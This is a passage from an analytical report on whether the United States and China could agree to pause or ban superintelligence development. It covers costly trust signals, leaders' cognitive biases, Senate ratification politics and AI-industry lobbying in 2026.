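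Both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the untrustworthy one gives up something it wants by cooperating. So there is always a first step that a trustworthy state will risk and an untrustworthy one will not. If trust, t, is below a half, these payoffs require α to be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). With trust of 25 per cent, the first step should have between half and all of the stakes of the second. If it is smaller, an untrustworthy state will also cooperate so that it can exploit its rival later, and if it is larger, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk. With trust of 10 per cent, the range shrinks to between a fifth and a quarter, but it never disappears. Kydd concludes that states that only want security can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

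Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of one another, reply that real signals are nearly always either too easy to fake to be convincing or too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd's model predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most often after a medium-sized first step. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first step was smallest, and nearly 85 per cent when it was largest.

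But the signals worked much less well than theory predicts. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after a medium-sized first step. Some of those steps should have led every such pair to cooperate. The narrow range of first steps that suits very low trust may therefore be of little practical use.

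Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985. Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, told the United Nations he would make large cuts in Soviet forces, and let the countries of Eastern Europe leave Soviet control. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would hardly have made these concessions. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, add that accepting inspections under the missile treaty was an act of trust, because it meant accepting vulnerability.

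Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, also interprets the end of the Cold War as a growth of trust. The case would be stronger evidence that trust mattered if the Soviet economy had been healthy. A hostile government that could no longer afford its army might have made some of the same military cuts, although it would have had less reason to give up Eastern Europe.

### What would a costly signal look like in AI?

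The most obvious ways for a state to show that it is worried, not racing, are to halt its largest training runs and admit foreign inspectors, but the size of the step matters. A week's pause would barely set back a racing state, while most worried governments would not risk dismantling every large data centre. A pause of several months, or foreign monitoring of a large share of the country's AI chips, would lie between the two. Publishing safety research would prove little if a racing state would want to do the research anyway.

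The rival must also be able to see the signal and understand how much the sender is giving up. If China paused, American officials might conclude that it had merely run short of chips. If the United States paused with a long lead, Chinese officials might think it was giving up very little.

Critics object that a country leading in AI may lose its lead if it pauses. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

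Roussel and colleagues' model gives an idea of how much a leader would give up. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both race, and that its rival will race whatever the leader does.

| Outcome | Leader races | Leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wins safely | 75% | 62% |
| Rival wins safely | 10% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 6% |

The objection is partly right, since the rival becomes three times as likely to win safely. But the leader is still more likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half. The objection is much stronger when the rivals are equal, because a state that pauses alone cuts its own chance of a safe victory from about 43 to 18 per cent and reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent.

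The leader could resume after a fixed period if its rival did not respond, much as Irving suggests for companies. But a rival that knew the date could wait for the pause to end, and a short pause is weaker evidence of good intentions. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much. The United States and China could begin by monitoring a few data centres on each side and then add more. Each step would take time, however, and both countries would get closer to superintelligence while they learned to trust each other.

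## How do leaders' judgements depart from rational calculation?

The rational state in the earlier models knows its options, gives every outcome a probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. No government can do all of this. In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people have limited information, time and attention, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality.

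Settling for good enough is often sensible, because looking for something better takes time and effort. But the choice then depends on which options leaders consider first. A president can decide in an afternoon to try to stay ahead of China, whereas officials would need months to work out whether they could verify a treaty on superintelligence. A busy government might therefore race without comparing the two. Psychologists have also found biases, which are errors that tend to go in one direction, and several affect how leaders would judge a treaty.

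### Misreading a rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders fit new information into what they believe about another country. Leaders tend to see the other country's policy as more hostile and more centrally planned than it is, and they assume the other country knows that they mean no harm.

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) explains that people attribute what others do too much to character and too little to circumstances. In a classic study, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro guessed that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew that someone else had chosen the side. When a disliked rival behaves well, the error reverses, and people credit circumstances instead of character. If China admitted foreign inspectors, suspicious American officials might say that sanctions had forced it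 to.

Leaders can also overestimate how clearly others see their intentions. In 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that China could not have doubted that the forces' intentions towards it were peaceful. China had warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

Asking leaders to imagine the other side's view may not ease tensions. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran the same survey experiment in China and the United States. They found signs of a security dilemma in both publics, especially the Chinese one, and taking the other side's perspective often made people favour escalation. In an experiment by Wayne and colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less after new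 information. A state trying to build trust through costly signals may therefore barely change a committee's mind.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that such misjudgements are most dangerous while nobody knows how close each side is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. But Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that competition is already leading developers to cut corners.

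### Taking risks to avoid a loss

In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have or think they should have. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In one classroom experiment, students who had just received a mug valued it at $7.12 on average, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.50.

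Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that a gain of x is worth x^0.88 to a typical person and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. Suppose a treaty would leave a state with a position worth 50. Racing would bring it 100 if it won and 0 if it lost. A leader who maximized expected value would race if the chance of winning was above 50 per cent. By the formula, the answer depends on what the leader thinks of as normal:

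| What the leader treats as normal | How the treaty looks | Chance of winning needed to race |
|---|---|---|
| The position under the treaty | No change | 69% |
| Victory in the race | A loss of 50 | 46% |

People also give extra weight to certainty, so a sure loss is especially hard to accept. Most people would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of this effect, the two figures in the table move further apart, to about 79 and 36 per cent. A state that regards technological leadership as its right, or that has just fallen behind, may therefore take a gamble it would otherwise reject.

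Loss aversion also makes disarmament look unfair to each side. If two countries each destroy a tenth of their weapons, each feels its own loss more than its rival's. The same would apply to data centres, so states might find it easier to agree on limits before building the chips than to dismantle them afterwards. But once a ban had lasted long enough to seem normal, loss aversion would help protect it. A rational state that thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good would break a ban if it put the risk of doom below 10 per cent. With the value function above and no change to the probabilities, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

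### Too sure of the answer

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he reports that when officials gave numerical answers, statements they called 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Of the officials, 96 per cent would have done better had they been less certain every time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

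In Roussel and colleagues' model with a catastrophe cost of 4, a state should pause if its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to pause. An official who is 90 per cent sure that the rival will race gives it only a 10 per cent chance of pausing, and so would race. But if judgements made with that much confidence were right only 57 per cent of the time, the rival would be 43 per cent likely to pause, and pausing would be the better choice.

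Overconfidence can also prevent two states from finding a deal they would both accept. In the earlier example, two states divide $100 and each expects to lose $20 from the dangers of a race. If each thinks it has more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, no split satisfies both. If each expects to lose $40, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. Greater danger therefore makes a deal possible even when leaders are more overconfident about winning, but only if they are not equally overconfident that they can control the AI.

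Friedman's officials may be less overconfident when making real decisions, which most people take more seriously than surveys. The study also included no Chinese officials. Careful procedures can even make people underconfident. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the forecasts were too cautious. And overconfidence could favour a treaty if it made an official wrongly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone.

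### Harms too large to feel

People often respond weakly to the size of a disaster. In a survey in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Leaders who felt the same way about human deaths would see extinction as little worse than other catastrophes. By the ban formula, a leader who felt that doom was nine times as bad as winning was good would break a ban if the risk of doom were below 10 per cent. If doom felt only three times as bad, that threshold would rise to 25 per cent.

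An AI catastrophe is easier to ignore because none has ever happened. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight, but those who learn from experience tend to give it too little, because most of them have never seen it. An official who has watched hundreds of AI releases pass without a catastrophe may feel safer than the evidence justifies. A vivid warning can have the opposite effect, even if it provides little evidence about the true risk.

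People also believe what they want to be true. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, when the real figure is about a third. A government that has spent hundreds of billions on AI strongly wants to believe that AI is safe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how denial can spread through a group. If other people's recklessness is going to do great harm, the truth is more painful to face, so each person has more reason to deny it. An official who is convinced that China will race whatever happens might therefore find it hard to believe that the race could be fatal, and would then feel less of the fear that might have led to a treaty.

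### Do most biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon noticed that almost all the biases on their list favour hawks, whom they define as people who tend to be suspicious and aggressive in a conflict and less trusting when settling it. A leader listening to a hawk and a dove would therefore find the hawk more convincing than the hawk's arguments deserved.

One of these biases leads people to value an offer less when it comes from an enemy. Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it. American and Chinese leaders might likewise think less of an AI treaty if the other country drafted it.

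People also misjudge decisions that unfold in stages. Tversky and Kahneman offered people a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose in advance, and 74 per cent took the $30. But when asked to choose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, which are the same odds overall, 58 per cent preferred the $45. In the first version, people ignored the first stage, where the game would probably end with them winning nothing. Israeli hawks in the 1970s similarly argued that the Sinai Peninsula would be invaluable in a war with Egypt, and overlooked that returning it would make war less likely. An official who opposes a treaty because the country will need its chips in an AI race makes the same mistake if he forgets that the treaty could prevent the race.

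Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that they have no deep explanation for their pattern and that the experiments behind it did not involve conflict between states. In the 1930s, European politicians would have done better to blame more of Hitler's conduct on his character. Kertzer and three colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that aggressive choices became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate. This shows that advisers' temperament matters, but the hawks may sometimes have been right.

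### Are officials any better than the rest of us?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and experienced leaders might do better. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 experimental results for political elites with those from the same experiments on the public. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found a statistically significant difference in only 19.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, largely confirmed the result but found a weakness in it. They set aside 23 results that did not really test political decisions. In the remaining 139, the experimenters' intervention had a significant effect on elites in only 30 cases and on the public in 28. Elites and the public will look alike when neither group responds to the intervention. In the 30 cases where elites responded, they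 differed from the public in 19. That proportion is probably too high, because selecting cases where elites responded strongly also selects cases where they differed from the public.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues concluded in a 2013 review of the evidence that experienced elites bargain more strategically than other people but are more prone to overconfidence. LeVeck, Hafner-Burton and colleagues then published an experiment in 2014 in which 102 American policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The elites were more likely than students or the public to reject low offers, although any offer was better than nothing. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton and colleagues also found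 that negotiators' patience and skill at strategic reasoning affect what kinds of treaty they prefer.

Studies of officials' judgement are rare. Many officials cannot accept the payments that researchers offer to students, as Hafner-Burton (2021) points out in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*. On balance, the evidence suggests that officials are more skilful than the public at some things but share many of its biases and are no less overconfident.

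Leaders also decide in groups, but in three large experiments on hawkish biases, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. Groups with diverse members did no better than groups with similar members.

### Racing against nobody

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee scientists feared Hitler would get the bomb first. But by mid-1942, the German authorities had decided they could not build one in time for the war. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the German scientists had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time because there was no German bomb to deter. His colleagues carried on and tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

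The early race was a reasonable response to what the Allies knew. Their reasons for continuing are harder to judge. Japan was still fighting, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so a rational government could have had new reasons to finish. The project had also spent most of its roughly $2 billion. People often persist with a project because of what they have already put into it, especially when they decide as a group or when the person who began it is still in charge. The case does not prove that past spending was why the Allies continued, but it shows that a race may continue after news that a rival has failed.

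The missile gap of about 1960 came from a false estimate. Soviet boasts were partly to blame, but American estimates also reflected the interests of those who made them. The air force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest figures for the Soviet arsenal, while the army and navy gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Soon after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that it did not exist, and satellite photographs had confirmed this by September 1961. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

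Honest uncertainty about the threat might lead a careful government to build some extra missiles as insurance, but it would not explain why the estimates matched each service's budget so well. AI companies and security agencies could likewise find reasons to believe that China is close behind or ahead.

### The case that states are rational

Mearsheimer and Rosato reject most of this. In *How States Think*, they examine ten of the decisions that other scholars most often call irrational, including Germany's conduct in July 1914, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the expansion of NATO. In each, they find that leaders relied on a credible theory and debated it freely. They classify four other decisions as non-rational, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, because its planners relied on discredited theories about spreading democracy by force and shut down discussion of what would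 happen after Baghdad fell.

Mearsheimer and Rosato also raise a fair objection to the experiments. In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with Yarhi-Milo in *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that people answering a survey for a small reward are more careless than leaders deciding whether their country survives.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political psychologist, replies that debate does not remove bias and can make it worse, and that nobody can reliably tell a real debate from a staged one. Mearsheimer and Rosato count Russia's invasion of Ukraine as rational, but days before it Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting at which every member of his Security Council agreed with him. Gluck adds that many senior Russian officials did not know the invasion was coming.

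In his 2023 *Review of Mearsheimer & Rosato's How States Think*, the historian Geoffrey Roberts finds the book's case studies quite convincing but thinks its test of rationality gives odd results. Stalin weighed outside advice mostly in his own head, and Roberts doubts that this made his foreign policy less rational than that of Brezhnev, who consulted his colleagues. Kertzer objects in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) that most psychologists want to correct particular assumptions about how people choose, not deny that people reason. He also thinks the book claims more than its evidence can support, because fourteen famous decisions, not chosen at random, cannot show how most states behave most of the time.

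Mearsheimer and Rosato expect the United States and China to act rationally and still compete, so the debate over whether states are rational matters less for a treaty than it seems to.

### When calculation is not enough

Some departures from rational calculation would help a treaty. Fear can make leaders attend to a danger that seems abstract in statistics. In 1983, Ronald Reagan watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a missile treaty with Gorbachev, though nobody knows how much the film contributed.

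A taboo goes further, because people who hold one refuse to consider an act even when it would benefit them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo helps explain why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. That taboo may be fragile. In a 2017 survey experiment by Sagan and Valentino, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. A taboo on building superintelligence could still restrain a government that put the risk at 5 per cent and would otherwise break a ban, but the taboo would have to take hold in every country able to build it.

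A sense of fairness can help or hinder agreement. *Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2015) found that people who care about others' payoffs exploit a strong bargaining position less, which helps some pairs avoid a breakdown in talks. But if the other side is selfish, they become just as selfish. *On gamesmen and fair men* reviews bargaining experiments in which sizable minorities rejected the opening offer, and most of those who did then proposed a deal that was worse for them than the one they had rejected. Americans also disagree about what fairness means. Some care more about equal treatment, and others about whether each country contributes its share. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, equal ceilings and equal percentage cuts could each seem fair to one side and insulting to the other.

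Leaders' wish to punish may also help a treaty hold. Barrett objected that in treaties among many countries, rational members would agree to drop a punishment that hurt them all. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find in *Shooting from the Hip* that people who decide quickly and intuitively lean towards retaliation, while careful thinkers lean towards diplomacy. A state that expected an angry response would have more reason to keep to a pause. But anger would also make leaders quicker to strike at a rival they wrongly suspected of cheating.

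## How do domestic politics change what a state will sign?

Even if every voter and official in a country reasoned perfectly, the country might not act like one rational person. Imagine three equally large groups voting on AI policy. The first fears superintelligence most, and prefers a ban to a pause and a pause to a race. The second wants safe superintelligence eventually, so it prefers a pause to a race and a race to a ban. The third thinks a pause would only let China catch up. It prefers a race to a ban and a ban to a pause. Different majorities then prefer a ban to a pause, a pause to a race, and a race to a ban, so whatever the country does, a majority would prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

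Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, observed that senior officials in a government disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue. He suggested that scholars who use "the state" to mean its leaders should treat the term as plural.

### A deal has to pass at home

Putnam describes international talks as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with legislators, agencies, parties and interest groups at home. The deals that a country would ratify form its win-set, and two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Ratification need not involve a vote. Trade unions, for example, effectively take part in ratifying an austerity deal if they can wreck it by refusing to cooperate.

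Suppose the United States and China are dividing up the AI chips that a treaty would permit, and China would ratify any deal that left the United States with no more than 70 per cent of them. What the Senate would accept depends on how many senators have to agree:

| Senate votes needed | Smallest American share the Senate would ratify | American shares both countries would ratify |
|---|---|---|
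| A simple majority | 50% | 50% to 70% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 60% to 70% |
| All senators | 75% | None |

The two-thirds rule helps the American negotiators, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything below 60 per cent. If every senator had to agree, there would be no deal. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Negotiators also have reason to exaggerate such limits, and if both sides do, they may miss a deal both countries would have ratified.

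A narrow win-set also makes a country's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but people at home prevent it. Inspections do not solve this problem, so China might refuse to dismantle any data centres until the US Senate had voted. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

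Domestic divisions sometimes make a deal easier to reach. If 45 per cent of legislators would accept only equal ceilings on chips, 45 per cent only equal percentage cuts, and 10 per cent either, each deal would win 55 per cent of the vote, and negotiators could choose between them. If 90 per cent insisted on equal ceilings, only that deal would pass. But under a two-thirds rule, the divided legislature would reject both.

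Foreign pressure can also help officials who already want a policy. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate the economy, which he had publicly resisted but privately favoured. He probably could not have got the policy past his opponents at home without the summit. American officials who wanted limits on AI could similarly use a Chinese offer to win an argument in Washington. However, Putnam expects foreign persuasion to work better between friendly countries, and on economic rather than military questions.

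### How the Senate rejected the test ban

In September 1996, President Bill Clinton became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. He sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it for two years. When Democrats threatened to hold up other business, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered to hold a vote within days. He was confident that he had enough votes to defeat the treaty. The Democrats accepted because they might otherwise have had to wait until 2001.

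They soon realised that they would lose. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes their attempts to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter in favour of a delay, but under the Senate's rules all 100 had to consent, and a handful of the treaty's opponents refused. The treaty needed 67 votes. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators, including only four Republicans, voted for ratification, 51 voted against and one voted "present".

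*How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) reports a poll from that June in which 82 per cent of Americans, including 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Kimball, who supported the treaty, blames its defeat on Republican hostility to Clinton after the Monica Lewinsky scandal and on Clinton's failure to campaign until it was too late. Lott said senators had rejected the treaty because nobody could verify it. His side had serious arguments. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in American weapons would decline without tests, and Clinton's own officials admitted that small foreign tests might escape detection, though they thought such tests would not matter militarily.

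Republicans may have found these arguments more convincing than Democrats did, so the party-line vote does not prove that senators ignored them. The failed attempt to delay the vote is better evidence that domestic politics affected the result, because a few senators forced a vote that most of their colleagues wanted to postpone. Clinton continued the moratorium on testing that the United States had observed since 1992. The country therefore still refrained from testing, as the treaty required, but gave up the chance to bind others to do the same.

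### When leaders gain more than their citizens

A leader may also block a deal that would be good for the country. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from a war divided by his share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. A leader who would keep much of the plunder, or win glory while others bore the losses, has a bias above 1.

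Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 20 from the loser. On average, each country would gain 10 in plunder and lose 20, so an unbiased leader would keep the peace. A leader with a bias of 3 would count the gain as 30 and attack.

If the other leader is unbiased, he can still buy peace. A payment of 4 would be worth 12 to the biased leader, who expects a net gain of only 10 from war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want to fight and no payment can prevent war. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that avoids war if they can enforce the agreement. They also find that a country may benefit from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because rivals will pay more to keep him peaceful.

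The same idea applies to a ban on superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad for a country as winning is good, then by the earlier formula the country should keep a ban when the risk of doom is above 10 per cent. A leader who values winning three times as highly as the country does, but sees doom as equally bad, would keep the ban only if the risk was above 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent. If the risk was 15 per cent, he would race even though keeping the ban would be better for his country.

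Extinction limits this bias because a leader can shelter from a war while others die in it, but he cannot escape an AI that kills everyone. He might still expect to gain far more from victory than an ordinary citizen, but to accept a 50 per cent risk in this example, he would have to value winning nine times as highly as his country does. A leader can also be too cautious for his country's good. Jackson and Morelli point out that a politician who expects to lose office after a defeat may give too much weight to the losses from war.

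The wish to stay in office can make a leader reckless even when he gets no special share of the gains. Voters usually know less than the leader about whether a risk was worth taking, so they judge him by the result. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) shows that this discourages leaders from starting foolish wars but encourages them to continue wars they are losing. Such a leader would lose office if he made peace, so he fights on for a chance of keeping it.

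A race to superintelligence could tempt an unpopular leader in the same way. Imagine a leader who cares only about his life and his job. To him, living in office is worth 1, living out of office is worth 0.7 and dying is worth 0. The table shows how popularity affects the risk he would accept:

| | Unpopular leader | Popular leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of re-election if he signs a pause | 10% | 90% |
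| Chance of re-election if he races and nobody dies | 60% | 95% |
| Risk of death below which he races | 17% | 1.5% |

Short terms of office also make leaders less willing to sign. A treaty might lower share prices before the next election, whereas a catastrophe might happen under a later president. Each president could also leave stopping the race to the next. And if a treaty worked, voters who judge by results would never see the disaster it prevented. These temptations should weaken as superintelligence gets closer, since the leader who chose to race would probably still be in office when it arrived.

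### Agencies with aims of their own

The agencies below a leader have their own routines and interests. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that what looks like a government's choice may result from organisations following standard procedures, or from a compromise between officials who want different things. For example, the Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba secretly, but its crews laid out the launch sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs.

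Agencies can also ask for too much. During the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. Putnam warns that if each agency sets the demands on its own issue, foreign governments will almost certainly reject the package. In talks on superintelligence, the armed forces might ask for an exemption for military AI, the intelligence agencies might refuse to admit foreign inspectors, and trade officials might try to protect chip exports. Each demand has a rationale, but a treaty that met all of them would give China little reason to sign.

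### Money and votes in the United States

A treaty on superintelligence would impose large costs on a few companies and their investors, while everyone would share its benefits. Putnam expects the people with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest flotation on record, and was valued at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. By the earlier valuation of American lives, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be worth $44 trillion, about 25 times as much. But shareholders would see their losses the morning after a treaty was announced, and nobody could identify the people it had saved. As more Americans put their savings into AI companies, more will have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

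AI companies are spending more to influence politicians. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the news division of the watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" went towards opposing regulation.

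Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light AI regulation, had raised more than $140 million by April. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First, which backs candidates who favour safety rules. But by June, pro-safety groups had spent more on elections than pro-industry groups, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

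This spending achieved little in the elections. The two networks spent $21.3 million on one New York primary in June, which Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending had drawn attention to AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates.

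Companies may still have influence if politicians avoid the subject to keep such money out of their own races. These contests were also mainly about US domestic regulation, so they are weak evidence of how companies or senators would respond to a treaty.

AI companies disagree about regulation. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation for its own benefit. Leading companies can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, which is a reason to examine the details of such proposals, but a company's interest in a rule does not show that the danger is imaginary.

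Competition law complicates any agreement between companies. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public calls for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Whatever the courts decide, the threat of such suits gives companies a reason not to coordinate on their own. Congress could remove this obstacle by mandating the slowdown.

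Employees can also disagree with their employers. In July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who disagree about whether to slow AI development can still support building the tools to do so.

Much of the public would go further. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. This is less support than the test ban had when it fell 19 votes short in the Senate. Senators can safely ignore what most people think about an issue if it won't change how those people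 vote.

### China without a Senate

China's legislature is very unlikely to reject a treaty that Communist Party leaders want. This makes ratification easier but weakens China's bargaining position, because its diplomats cannot convincingly say that legislators would block a deal. However, powerful groups can veto a treaty without a democratic vote. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces had a special role in deciding whether to ratify a treaty limiting navies.

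Specialists on China have long described its policies as the result of bargaining within the state. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy projects and found that leaders needed the cooperation of ministries, provinces and state companies, which could delay or change decisions. Lieberthal later called this system fragmented authoritarianism. Xi Jinping has since concentrated power, so this bargaining may now affect how officials carry out a treaty more than whether China signs one.

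Some of these interests shaped China's 2023 rules for generative AI. In April, the Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, published a strict draft, and scholars and companies objected. In July, it issued milder final rules jointly with six other agencies, including those responsible for industry, science and economic planning. The final rules exempted AI that companies developed without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a superintelligence that a company was still building. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Chinese government has treated AI companies leniently because it wants the industry to grow.

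Foreign governments see little of these debates and may misread them. Putnam writes that even the allies who met at Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics. American officials might mistake one Chinese ministry's objections for the party's final position, or assume that if Xi made a promise, every province would report its data centres honestly.

### Can public pressure produce a treaty?

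Public pressure can widen a country's win-set, because politicians will accept more terms the more they would suffer for failing to reach an agreement. In the early 1980s, the American nuclear freeze movement tried to create such pressure for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A march in New York in June 1982 drew up to a million people. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze throughout.

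The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. But Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone in 1984, an election year, and signed a missile treaty with the Soviets in 1987. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves, since Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and made large concessions.

Reagan's reputation as a hawk may have helped the treaty at home, where the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Many scholars think hawks can make peace more easily because voters trust them not to give too much away. *The Ratification Premium* accepts the core of this argument but finds that dovish presidents can overcome their disadvantage by making deals with other politicians. Jimmy Carter, for example, offered public works projects to win over senators who were undecided about the Panama Canal treaty.

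Opposition to AI in 2026 has many causes. POGO lists job losses, electricity prices, water use and loneliness as well as the threat to human existence. Some of these critics might be satisfied with cheaper electricity. Others could support a limit on data centres without believing that AI might kill everyone, and their support would help a treaty pass. In September, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had made AI a top priority for the talks.

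A pro-treaty movement in only one country could also weaken that country's negotiators. Americans can campaign for a treaty much more freely than Chinese citizens can. If public pressure made an American president desperate to sign, China could hold out for a larger share of the permitted chips, and the resulting deal might concede too much to get 67 votes in the Senate.

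## How have states behaved when a danger was shared?

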